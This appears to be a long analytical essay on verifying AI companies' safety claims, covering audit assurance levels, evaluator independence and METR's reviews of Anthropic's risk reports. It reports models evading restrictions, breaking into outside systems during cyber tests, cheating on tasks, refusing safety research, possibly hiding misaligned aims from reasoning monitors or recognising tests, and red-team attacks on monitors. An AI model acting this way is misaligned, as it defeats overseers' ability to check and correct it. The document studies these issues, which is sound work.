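Anthropic's disclosure in July was a self-assessment that went against its own interest. It began searching its old test records two days after OpenAI's announcement, found the three incidents within another day and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. The two affected organisations that it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic evidently had a choice about disclosing, because Google was in the same position and chose to stay silent. The story might still have come out, since Irregular knew about it and other companies had the same problem.

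Anthropic had also acted on inconclusive results before, when it gave Claude Opus 4 the ASL-3 safeguards as a "precautionary and provisional" step without having established that the model needed them. Such caution is desirable in a company that judges itself, although Anthropic later said that the safeguards came at a reasonable cost, and they didn't prevent the launch.

In September 2026, OpenAI postponed a new model over safety concerns a few days after the Australian break-ins became public, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, which cites the BBC. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, identified the model as GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. In the company's own tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given.

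This is strong evidence that self-assessment can stop a release. OpenAI designed the tests, held the results and could have launched the model without outsiders knowing about the problem. In May, by contrast, work continued after staff had seen agents evading their restrictions. By September OpenAI had been through the Hugging Face attack and was facing an angry prime minister, so outside pressure may have made it take its own results more seriously. The two decisions also involved different models and probably different people, so the comparison can't show how much the pressure mattered.

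### Why these cases can't give a rate

People could compare these statements with events only because somebody managed to check them. The Hugging Face attack led to the discovery of the Medicare, Anthropic and Google cases. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in during a review it started after the attack. Anthropic searched its records because of OpenAI's announcement, and Irregular told Google what had happened after learning of the attack. If Hugging Face had noticed as little as the organisations that Claude entered, OpenAI's own alert might still have exposed the attack a few days later, or all four cases might have stayed hidden for much longer.

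To estimate how many safety claims are false, we need to know how many outsiders can check as well as how many they have shown to be false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies make 1,000 claims and outsiders show five to be false. If outsiders can check one claim in 20, and the claims they can check are typical, about 100 of the 1,000 are false. If they can check half, about 10 are false.

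The claims that outsiders can check probably aren't typical, either. A break-in at another company leaves evidence outside the developer's control, while an overconfident judgement about a model's hidden aims may leave none. Kept promises also attract little attention. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met two of its published safety goals, including one to launch ambitious security research, but this was always likely to get less coverage than the pause. Companies that delay a model without announcing it are also missing from these cases. Anthropic appears here so often partly because it publishes so much.

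Brinsa's *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of cases in which models had evaded controls or tried to. Most are not known to have caused harm, and some came from tests designed to provoke such behaviour. A rate can't be calculated from that count without the total number of tests.

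Anthropic reported that its July search found break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. The rate is low, but it covers only one company's cybersecurity tests and is accurate only if the search caught every break-in. Anthropic has since reported a fourth incident, which the July search missed, did not cover or came too early to catch.

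## How independent audits of AI companies are arranged

In an independent audit, outsiders see a company's non-public information and reach their own conclusions about its safety claims. An auditor with access to Anthropic's test records, for example, could check whether its July search caught every break-in. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) sets out a detailed proposal for such audits. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for METR and other organisations that review AI companies, so they have an interest in more of this work being done.

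Under one proposal, auditors would check whether a company's claims are true and compare its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. An auditor who only checked claims could confirm that a company had run a test without assessing whether the test was useful. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

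### Why audit the whole company?

Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part of a company correctly and draws the wrong conclusion about the rest. An auditor might approve the main chatbot and never see an internal model with much wider permissions. The company might relax a filter a week after the audit. A model might refuse a harmful request made in one conversation but help when somebody splits it into harmless-looking pieces. The public product might be well protected while the servers that hold the model's weights are not, so a thief could copy the weights and run the model without any safeguards.

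Auditors would look at the company's models and software, its computing hardware, and the way its staff make decisions. Someone who tested only the public version of Claude, for example, would not have noticed the missing classifiers on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

### Four levels of assurance

An audit can last three weeks or several years, so anyone relying on one needs to know which kind it is. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs and dates in the table are their rough estimates, and the dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assume that serious investment began soon after January 2026.

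| Level | Length and cost | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Undisclosed systems; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the internals of key systems; samples of logs; decision records; staff in several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
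| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models in full; any system, process or decision | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several separate teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

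The level describes how much confidence an audit can give, not how well the company did. In an AAL-3 audit, auditors could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

The levels differ most in how they treat deception. AAL-1 auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value. AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves, but still assume that nobody is deceiving them. AAL-3 auditors should catch most concealment, and AAL-4 is supposed to work even if the company does everything it can to cheat. Brundage and colleagues borrow the AAL-4 standard from arms control, and think the United States and China might one day need it to verify an agreement on AI.

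The recommended minimum for all frontier AI is AAL-1, and the near-term goal for the most advanced companies is AAL-2. Cost is unlikely to prevent a company as large as Anthropic from being audited at these levels.

### "Our safeguards block weapons requests"

Suppose a company makes this claim and hires AAL-1 auditors to check it. They would spend a few weeks sending the model their own requests for help with weapons, with the safety filters on and then off, to see how much the filters contribute. If 300 attempts all failed with the filters on, the auditors could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 100 attempts of the same kind would succeed. But a determined attacker would try other kinds. The auditors would also have to rely largely on the company's word about where else the filters run. They could fairly report that they had tried for a few weeks and found no way past the filters,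 which is a much narrower claim than the company's.

Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR read the unredacted report and a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, and questioned key employees in writing and in interviews. It mainly checked Anthropic's reasoning.

AAL-2 auditors would have months to do their work. They could repeat a sample of the company's own tests, attack the filters with more specialised methods, read about past incidents, and confirm that the model they tested is the one customers use. They could also ask the people who approved the release how they decided. These checks should expose a company that reported only favourable results.

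An audit that samples a company's platforms might not expose filters that were off in one part of the business. If a company ran its model on 20 platforms and the auditors examined five at random, they would have a one in four chance of picking any particular platform. An AAL-3 auditor would have the right to examine all 20 and would monitor them for changes.

### Why the higher levels were out of reach

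In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 was at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. One reason is that auditors at these levels must establish that the company has shown them everything. They could do part of this by accounting for its computing power. If a company's chips could do 100 units of work in a year and its declared projects used 97, any secret model can have used at most three. But this method would not reveal that a company had switched off a classifier or copied a model's weights onto a USB stick, because both use almost no computing power.

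The auditors would also have to keep monitoring the company, because it can change a safeguard in seconds. The records that would best reassure outsiders are often the ones a competitor or spy would most like to read. Engineers have some ideas for proving a fact about a system without revealing the system. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have taken part in trials of one such tool, but only on small models not in commercial use. Cryptographic proofs still need too much computing power to be practical at scale.

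AAL-3 could begin with simpler methods, such as vetting the auditors strictly and having them work on site at the company. Brundage and colleagues mention that American regulators already do this at nuclear power plants and the largest banks.

### How a company can shape a review

A company can influence a review without editing its conclusions. It usually chooses the reviewer, so it can pick one who tends to be lenient, and it may also pay the reviewer. METR states on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, although companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access to their models.

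An audit's findings also depend on how much time the auditors have and which records they can see. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. According to Reuters, the investigation took six days over three visits, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. If they had kept to the original schedule, they would have written their report from less complete records. A company dealing with an emergency may struggle to find all its own data, so the gaps need not mean that OpenAI acted in bad faith.

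After an audit, a company may be able to redact the report or refuse to let the reviewer publish it. Reuters saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the AI company's consent. Such a clause can reasonably protect trade secrets, but a trade secret can also be evidence of danger. For example, how much Claude speeds up Anthropic's research would interest OpenAI and is also central to judging whether AI development might get out of control.

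Evaluators can feel pressure even when they take no fee, and the prospect of future work may be the hardest influence to remove. METR and Redwood acknowledged that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected their judgements in drafting, editing and redacting their report. They changed its tone and emphasis in response to OpenAI's comments, but they stood by their findings and said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

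### Choosing and paying auditors differently

The mildest remedy for auditors' conflicts of interest is disclosure. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts with public terms and public registers of auditors' financial ties. These would help, but in experiments where advisers helped people estimate the value of a jar of coins, people who knew about an adviser's conflict of interest still didn't discount the advice enough.

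Stricter proposals would bar a lead auditor from owning shares in the company, require people to wait before moving between auditors and AI companies, and stop an audit firm from depending heavily on any one client. Other industries often treat getting 10% or 15% of a firm's fees from one client as the point where dependence becomes a concern. AI auditors may find it hard to stay below that level because there are so few frontier developers. A firm with five equally large clients and no other business would get 20% of its fees from each.

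AEF-1 is an early standard for AI evaluators from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations. It requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest and forbids payment that depends on the result. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. In his example, a company offers the person evaluating it a job at four times his salary, plus shares. Bak-Coleman also points out that the standard lets an evaluator's donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that it cannot stop a company from using future access to pressure evaluators.

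Changing who pays would address more of the problem. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, and business customers as possible payers. They don't recommend one, because there is little evidence on how well each would work, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026. Insurers have a reason to want accurate audits, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. However, an insurer that has capped its payout has no financial reason to care how much worse a disaster gets beyond the cap.

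Having someone other than the company pay the auditor wouldn't help much if the company could still choose the auditor. The Gujarat trial changed both who paid the auditors and who chose them at once, and California officials have suggested that the state might assign AI auditors.

The auditors would also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues favour a body modelled on the one Congress created to oversee the auditors of American public companies after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. The new body could repeat some audits and withdraw the credentials of auditing firms that did them badly.

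### The dispute over publication

By autumn 2026, leaders of AI companies were promising outside evaluators a good deal of editorial freedom. Dario Amodei wrote in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed a few days later that they should have "editorial independence".

On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders published AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. They asked that evaluators control their own reports, accept no reward that depends on their findings, and do no other significant business with the company. They also asked each company to admit several evaluation organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. By October the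 letter had more than 200 signatures, including Geoffrey Hinton's.

Later in September, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes independent evaluation among its four safety measures. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as signatories. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the signatories did not specify how the evaluations should work. A company could therefore choose a friendly evaluator, show it very little, forbid it to publish, and still claim to have followed the accord.

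In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people who knew about the negotiations said that as of 5 October, several weeks after Amodei's promise, both companies still wanted strict editorial control. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. One of the people said the companies had discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

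Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said that it redacts confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

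These replies are only partial denials. Anthropic denied that the description fitted all of its talks, so it may have fitted some, and OpenAI denied wanting control over whole reports. However, Reuters relied mostly on unnamed sources, and negotiators often open with demands they expect to drop. One person told Reuters that Anthropic's position seemed to have softened by 8 October.

### Anthropic's three tiers

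On 14 October, METR proposed that developers should let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. The next day, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors.

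Reuters described a system with three tiers.

| Tier | What the evaluator can see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Information for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve the report |
| Second | More information | The evaluator, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge publicly |
| Third | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Much the same as the second tier |

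METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems, and according to UA.News, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture are off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed.

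METR's arrangement looks like AAL-2 with some features of AAL-3 by the standards of Brundage and colleagues. METR has deep, continuing access and takes no fee, which fits the AAL-3 rule that someone other than the company must fund the audit. But AAL-3 auditors would see everything about the models and could examine any area they liked.

The third tier comes fairly close to what Amodei promised, but the first does not. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. After the review, Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom to publish. A trial period is a sensible precaution with secrets this sensitive, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to avoid annoying Anthropic, which will use the review to judge it.

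In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Under these terms, METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know what METR concluded and roughly what is missing, but have to trust METR's judgement of the evidence. This is much better than having to trust Anthropic's judgement, provided METR is independent and competent.

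OpenAI has given outsiders access for specific projects. In addition to the Hugging Face investigation, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to catch misbehaving models inside the company, according to METR. OpenAI has also published extracts from its contracts for pre-release testing. It has promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, and it says the company and the evaluator should agree on scope and access before testing begins. Such an agreement protects the evaluator if the company tries to change the terms midway, but it could hinder an evaluator who finds something unexpected and needs to look further.

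### Can six people audit Anthropic?

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said of METR's team at Anthropic that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," though he would rather have them there than not. Anthropic had compared the team to the examiners whom regulators station inside big banks. Krell replied that those banks get whole teams with decades of experience. He expects the six to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

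The six METR employees involved probably can't cover everything, since Anthropic's August risk report lists eight pathways to catastrophe. But a small team that can follow the evidence may find more than a much larger one that sees only a prepared file. The audit's value depends largely on whether METR chooses what to examine and tells readers what it left out. John Strand, who owns a security firm, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

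Auditors will find it hard to recruit more staff. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI at specialised nonprofits and government institutes, and put METR's staff at between 21 and 50. Six people at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would total 36, which could be more than METR's entire staff. METR has since raised about $71 million, so it can hire, but it competes with companies that can make an ordinary employee rich. Academics and accounting firms could fill some of the gaps, with specialists working under a lead auditor. The companies' idea of barring evaluators from working at two labs at once would make the shortage worse.

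The tests are also immature. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' safety association, notes that there are no technical standards for testing dangerous capabilities, which makes different assessors' results hard to compare. A model can also answer the same question differently each time, so even a carefully repeated test may not give the same result. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Even full access to Anthropic's systems would not let an auditor test reliably for hidden aims if no reliable method existed.

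The Forum expects less of outside assessment than Brundage and colleagues do. It thinks assessors can complement a company's internal work but not replace it, because the company's staff know their systems best. It describes three uses for assessors: checking the company's tests, trying different tests, and supplying extra expertise or labour. In the last case, the outsiders may be helping to produce the self-assessment rather than checking it, so readers learn very little from a system card that merely mentions "third-party testing". The Forum also lets companies decide when to bring assessors in and how deeply they should look. That discretion makes sense for saving effort on weak models, but a company could also use it to hide problems.

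Companies have reason to worry about leaks through outside evaluators. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using publicly available models, and in the other, attackers probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an evaluator with access to several AI companies would be an attractive target. Having evaluators use company laptops and work in supervised offices reduces this danger without giving the company control over their conclusions. Having an employee watch the evaluators poses more risk to the audit, because other staff may be less willing to talk about a problem in front of a colleague.

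The last objection is that evaluators and AI companies are too closely connected. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces the ties between the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members, the companies, and charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk. For example, the chief executive of Guidelight, one of the organisations he examines, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

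Such ties are a reason to check the evaluators' work, but they don't show that any particular finding is wrong. The bias could also go either way, since a donor with shares in Anthropic might prefer a reassuring report, while one who fears human extinction might prefer an alarming one. Excluding everyone who has worked at an AI company would also remove many of the people who know where to look for problems. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees do narrow technical jobs under a lead auditor without those ties. That would limit their influence over the verdict, although the lead auditor would still need to know enough to spot their mistakes.

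## What outside reviewers found when they checked company claims

METR's reviews of Anthropic are a test of whether close ties make evaluators lenient. METR reviewed Anthropic's written risk assessments five times between October 2025 and November 2026. In four reviews, it accepted the company's overall rating but disputed parts of the case for it. In the other, it found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion.

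The first two reviews covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own, such as quietly weakening safety research. Two others covered AI systems that automate research and development (R&D).

| Published | Anthropic's claim | What METR could use | METR's verdict | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low | Unredacted report, internal critique, written answers, interviews | Agreed | The model might have bad aims that never appear in its written reasoning |
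| 12 March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 is very low | Unredacted report, internal critique, answers to over two dozen questions | Agreed | The model may recognise tests, and its abilities may be greater than Anthropic showed |
| 8 May 2026 | Risk from automated R&D is very low | The report and other non-public material | Conclusion not adequately supported | Weak support for the rating |
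| 20 October 2026 | Risk from misalignment is low | Anthropic's internal report only | Agreed | Methodology |
| 5 November 2026 | Risk from automated R&D is low | Private report and extensive internal data | Agreed | July's models may already have crossed an early-warning threshold |

### A checklist answer that changed

Claude models work through a problem in text before they answer, and Anthropic's monitors check that text for signs of bad intentions. The monitoring works less well if training has penalised the model for writing such intentions down, because the model may learn to keep the intentions but leave them out of the text.

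METR therefore gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not directly shaped this text. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first answered that the training pressure on the text was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR still relied on Anthropic for the evidence.

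METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. Anthropic invited volunteers on its internal chat, but METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. That employee's account broadly matched the checklist, which is only mildly reassuring, since one person knows a small part of what happens in a large company.

The main dispute was about concealment. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly agreed, but thought that hiding a bad aim might not be a complex task. A model could pick up bad habits in training that never show up in its reasoning, just as a habitual liar doesn't have to think "now I will lie". Opus 4 might also recognise a safety test without writing that down, and behave better there than elsewhere.

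METR also found some of the supporting evidence weak. Researchers had trained a model to have a hidden flaw and shown that auditors could find it, but METR thought the flaw was so broad and easy to trigger that this was little evidence that auditors could find subtler ones. Anthropic also treated Opus 4's weakness against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules, as a sign that it was unreliable at complex work. METR thought this was "barely any evidence", since a model that is easy to trick can still be good at complex work.

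METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because Opus 4 had such limited abilities, but that reason gets weaker as new models become more capable.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones, some of them new. At least 12 of the original 23 therefore no longer appear, many because Anthropic had improved its report.

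### Sixteen employees

Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't replace an entry-level researcher rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. None of them believed that better tools could make the model such a replacement within three months. However, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) pointed out that five had first answered differently. Three had thought it likely, and two had thought it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them.

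The people who gave the worrying answer may have misunderstood the question. METR thought the follow-up might also have put pressure on them, but couldn't tell how much without a fuller description of it. Even without pressure, if Anthropic went back only to these people, the number of worrying answers could only go down, because anyone who had said "no" by mistake never got a chance to correct it. Rerunning only the tests a model fails biases the results in the same way.

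METR classed the wording of the survey result as a minor issue. It was more concerned that Opus 4.6 might recognise Anthropic's artificial test scenarios, and that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model couldn't do. METR's verdict was "uncertain" on the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment.

Some of these doubts came from cheating that METR observed in its own tests, without relying on Anthropic's account. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 had cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR's equipment and its checks for cheating differed between the two models.

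Anthropic also told METR privately that an experiment on Opus 4.6's ability to complete hidden tasks had methodological faults, and that the model had probably done worse at the tasks than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained faults nobody had caught.

Anthropic revised its report after reading METR's draft, and METR then removed two significant and six minor issues. Anthropic had based its central argument on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. One of the significant issues was METR's objection that dangerous aims could plausibly arise in other stages of training.

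METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said it was more confident in this conclusion because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

In January 2026, before the release, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic discovered this only in August. METR's remark about public use was still true, but the lack of known incidents was weaker evidence than it had seemed in March, because nobody had yet searched the test records properly. METR had recommended in October 2025 that Anthropic put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents.

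Anthropic's July search missed the records of the January incident. The company found them while assembling transcripts for an outside review by METR, before METR had read anything. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

### More cautious claims about concealment

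Anthropic's claims about what its models can hide have become more cautious. In 2025 it said Opus 4 was "not capable of reliably hiding its reasoning" on complex tasks. In early 2026 it said Opus 4.6 was "very unlikely" to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from the company's assessment. By August, it claimed only that its models were "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities".

The three claims cover somewhat different abilities, but they moved in the direction METR had been urging. Anthropic's August report also acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, a possibility METR had raised in both earlier reviews. Anthropic might have become more cautious even without METR, because its models had become more capable.

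Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this August argument for METR using only Anthropic's internal report. According to thezvi's summary, they questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low. They made small changes in response to Anthropic's comments but did not change any conclusions. Their agreement is evidence that the argument is sound if Anthropic's evidence is right, but with so little access, they could not easily check whether that evidence was complete.

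### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

METR was least satisfied with Anthropic's February assessment of automated R&D. AI systems that do AI research could produce new abilities faster than anyone can prepare for them, and Anthropic rated this risk as very low for Opus 4.6 and weaker models. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." This criticism doesn't mean the risk was high, because a poorly supported conclusion can still be true.

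This verdict comes from the updated version of the review. In its announcement, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report as that version anticipated. But it recommended that readers use the original review, which covers the report as METR first received it. That is good advice for judging a company's self-assessment, because a corrected report doesn't show how much the company got right by itself.

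In August, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). A personal blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says the company is noticeably less sure about this area than before because its best task-based tests had become too easy to be informative.

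METR then carried out its own study with extensive access to internal data. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, as quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The uncertainty range was about 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration.

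These figures don't contradict Anthropic's. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 60% of the increase, AI has made progress 1.6 times as fast, and "not yet twice" is correct. If progress has tripled, the same share means AI has made it 2.2 times as fast, and Anthropic is wrong. Progress in capabilities is also not quite the same as the speed of research. Anthropic's statement may well be true, but METR's study makes it hard to have much confidence in it.

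According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so its findings are unlikely to simply reflect its expectations. He also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already. METR was more guarded in its formal review, where it called this plausible for the July models and agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low.

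A few days after METR's study, Anthropic published a system card for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and still did not treat the threshold as crossed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi accuses the company of gaslighting its readers. He acknowledges that METR's estimate was for a different internal model, but thinks the two models are reasonably close in capability. A few days is also very little time to respond to a long report. His complaint will be much stronger if Anthropic's next risk report gives the same answer without explaining where METR went wrong.

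### When reviewers attack the safeguards

METR has also tested safeguards directly. In March 2026 it published the results of a test in which one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic. In October it published a similar test at OpenAI, which it conducted with Redwood Research. Both tests uncovered new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*.

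The Anthropic results appeared two weeks after METR had agreed that sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because of Anthropic's monitoring and security. They don't refute that rating, because an expert given three weeks will find flaws in most software, and Opus 4.6 might not have found the same ones. But a reviewer who only reads about a safeguard has little chance of finding such flaws. METR's March review recommended this kind of testing. It also recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly all use of its programming tool, Claude Code, instead of 10%.

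### Six days at OpenAI

*METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls METR's work on the Hugging Face attack a "six-day investigation". But METR and Redwood had to work from incomplete transcripts until their last visit.

The one-week period that OpenAI set for its outside investigators covered what the agents did during the attack, but not why the company had missed the warning signs in May. OpenAI described and criticised that failure itself, but because it hadn't asked the investigators to examine it, their report can't confirm whether OpenAI's account is complete.

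METR and Redwood stood by their conclusions but admitted that worry about future access had affected their report. Readers should therefore trust the criticisms in it more than the absence of others. A criticism the investigators made despite that worry is probably well founded, but they may have left others out because there was no problem or because they decided that raising it wasn't worth the trouble. They said they had left out nothing else important, but they were judging their own restraint, and people are poor at detecting their own bias.

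### How much agreement is worth

In a hypothetical set of 100 safety claims, 80 are true, 5 are false and rest on bad reasoning, and 15 are false and rest on misleading evidence, such as a search that missed some records. A reviewer who reasons perfectly but sees only the company's evidence would reject the 5 badly reasoned claims and accept the other 95. The reviewer's agreement would raise a reader's confidence in a claim from 80% to 84% (80/95), and a second perfect reviewer with the same documents wouldn't raise it further. If the reviewer also gathered independent evidence that exposed 10 of the 15 remaining false claims, confidence would rise to 94% (80/85).

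In its first two reviews, METR objected mostly to Anthropic's reasoning. But the classifiers that were off for eleven months and the break-ins during tests, Anthropic's most embarrassing discoveries of 2026, were things it hadn't known about its own operations. It would be unfair to blame METR for not finding that the classifiers were off, because they guard against biological weapons and METR was reviewing sabotage.

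A reviewer can also share a company's assumptions. In both sabotage reviews, METR agreed that the overall risk was low if the risk was low along each pathway on Anthropic's list. The lists included a model copying itself out of the company's control and a model sabotaging another AI developer's research. Neither list had a separate entry for a model breaking into an unrelated organisation during a badly isolated test, as happened at Anthropic. Those break-ins weren't catastrophes, so the lists may still have been adequate for their purpose. But if Anthropic and METR had both overlooked a catastrophic pathway, their agreement would not have revealed it.

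Some Claude models before Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not been a significant obstacle in its own work, but that it was "especially prevalent" when the UK AI Security Institute tested the models. The institute, a government body that can bring its own tests, presumably gave the models different tasks. Anthropic said that Opus 4.6 refused much less. METR wanted to know why, and withdrew its objection after Anthropic gave it an explanation that has not been made public.

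The UK institute also reported an incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. This incident is separate from the four that Anthropic found in its records.

SecureBio's pilot review of the biology chapter in Anthropic's August report has a specialist examine a subject that METR's reviews leave out. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company has already retroactively worsened its own rating for known chemical and biological weapons after finding that the classifiers had been off. Anthropic had also changed its threshold for novel weapons since its previous risk report, so SecureBio needs to judge the threshold as well as the test results.

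The system card for Mythos 5.2 describes a test in which teams used the model on demanding biology tasks. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5, but no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the company's threshold for novel weapons. thezvi agreed, but wanted to know what score would have changed that conclusion. SecureBio could ask Anthropic the same question, but under the terms of its pilot, Anthropic has to approve anything SecureBio publishes.

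## Lawsuits, investigations and testimony from insiders

Anthropic can stop SecureBio from publishing its review, but it can't refuse a court order to hand over documents. A court can also make executives answer questions under oath, where lying is a crime. However, it will decide whether somebody broke a particular law, not whether a model is safe in general, and consumer law and securities law set different tests for the same statement.

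### What a parent would understand

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the US ban on deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and concerns something likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. Leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive.

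The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before advertising it. This requirement is useful for policing safety claims because outsiders often can't verify them. If a company advertises that its filters stop 99% of requests for help with weapons, the FTC can win without working out the real percentage, by showing that the company never ran tests good enough to support the figure.

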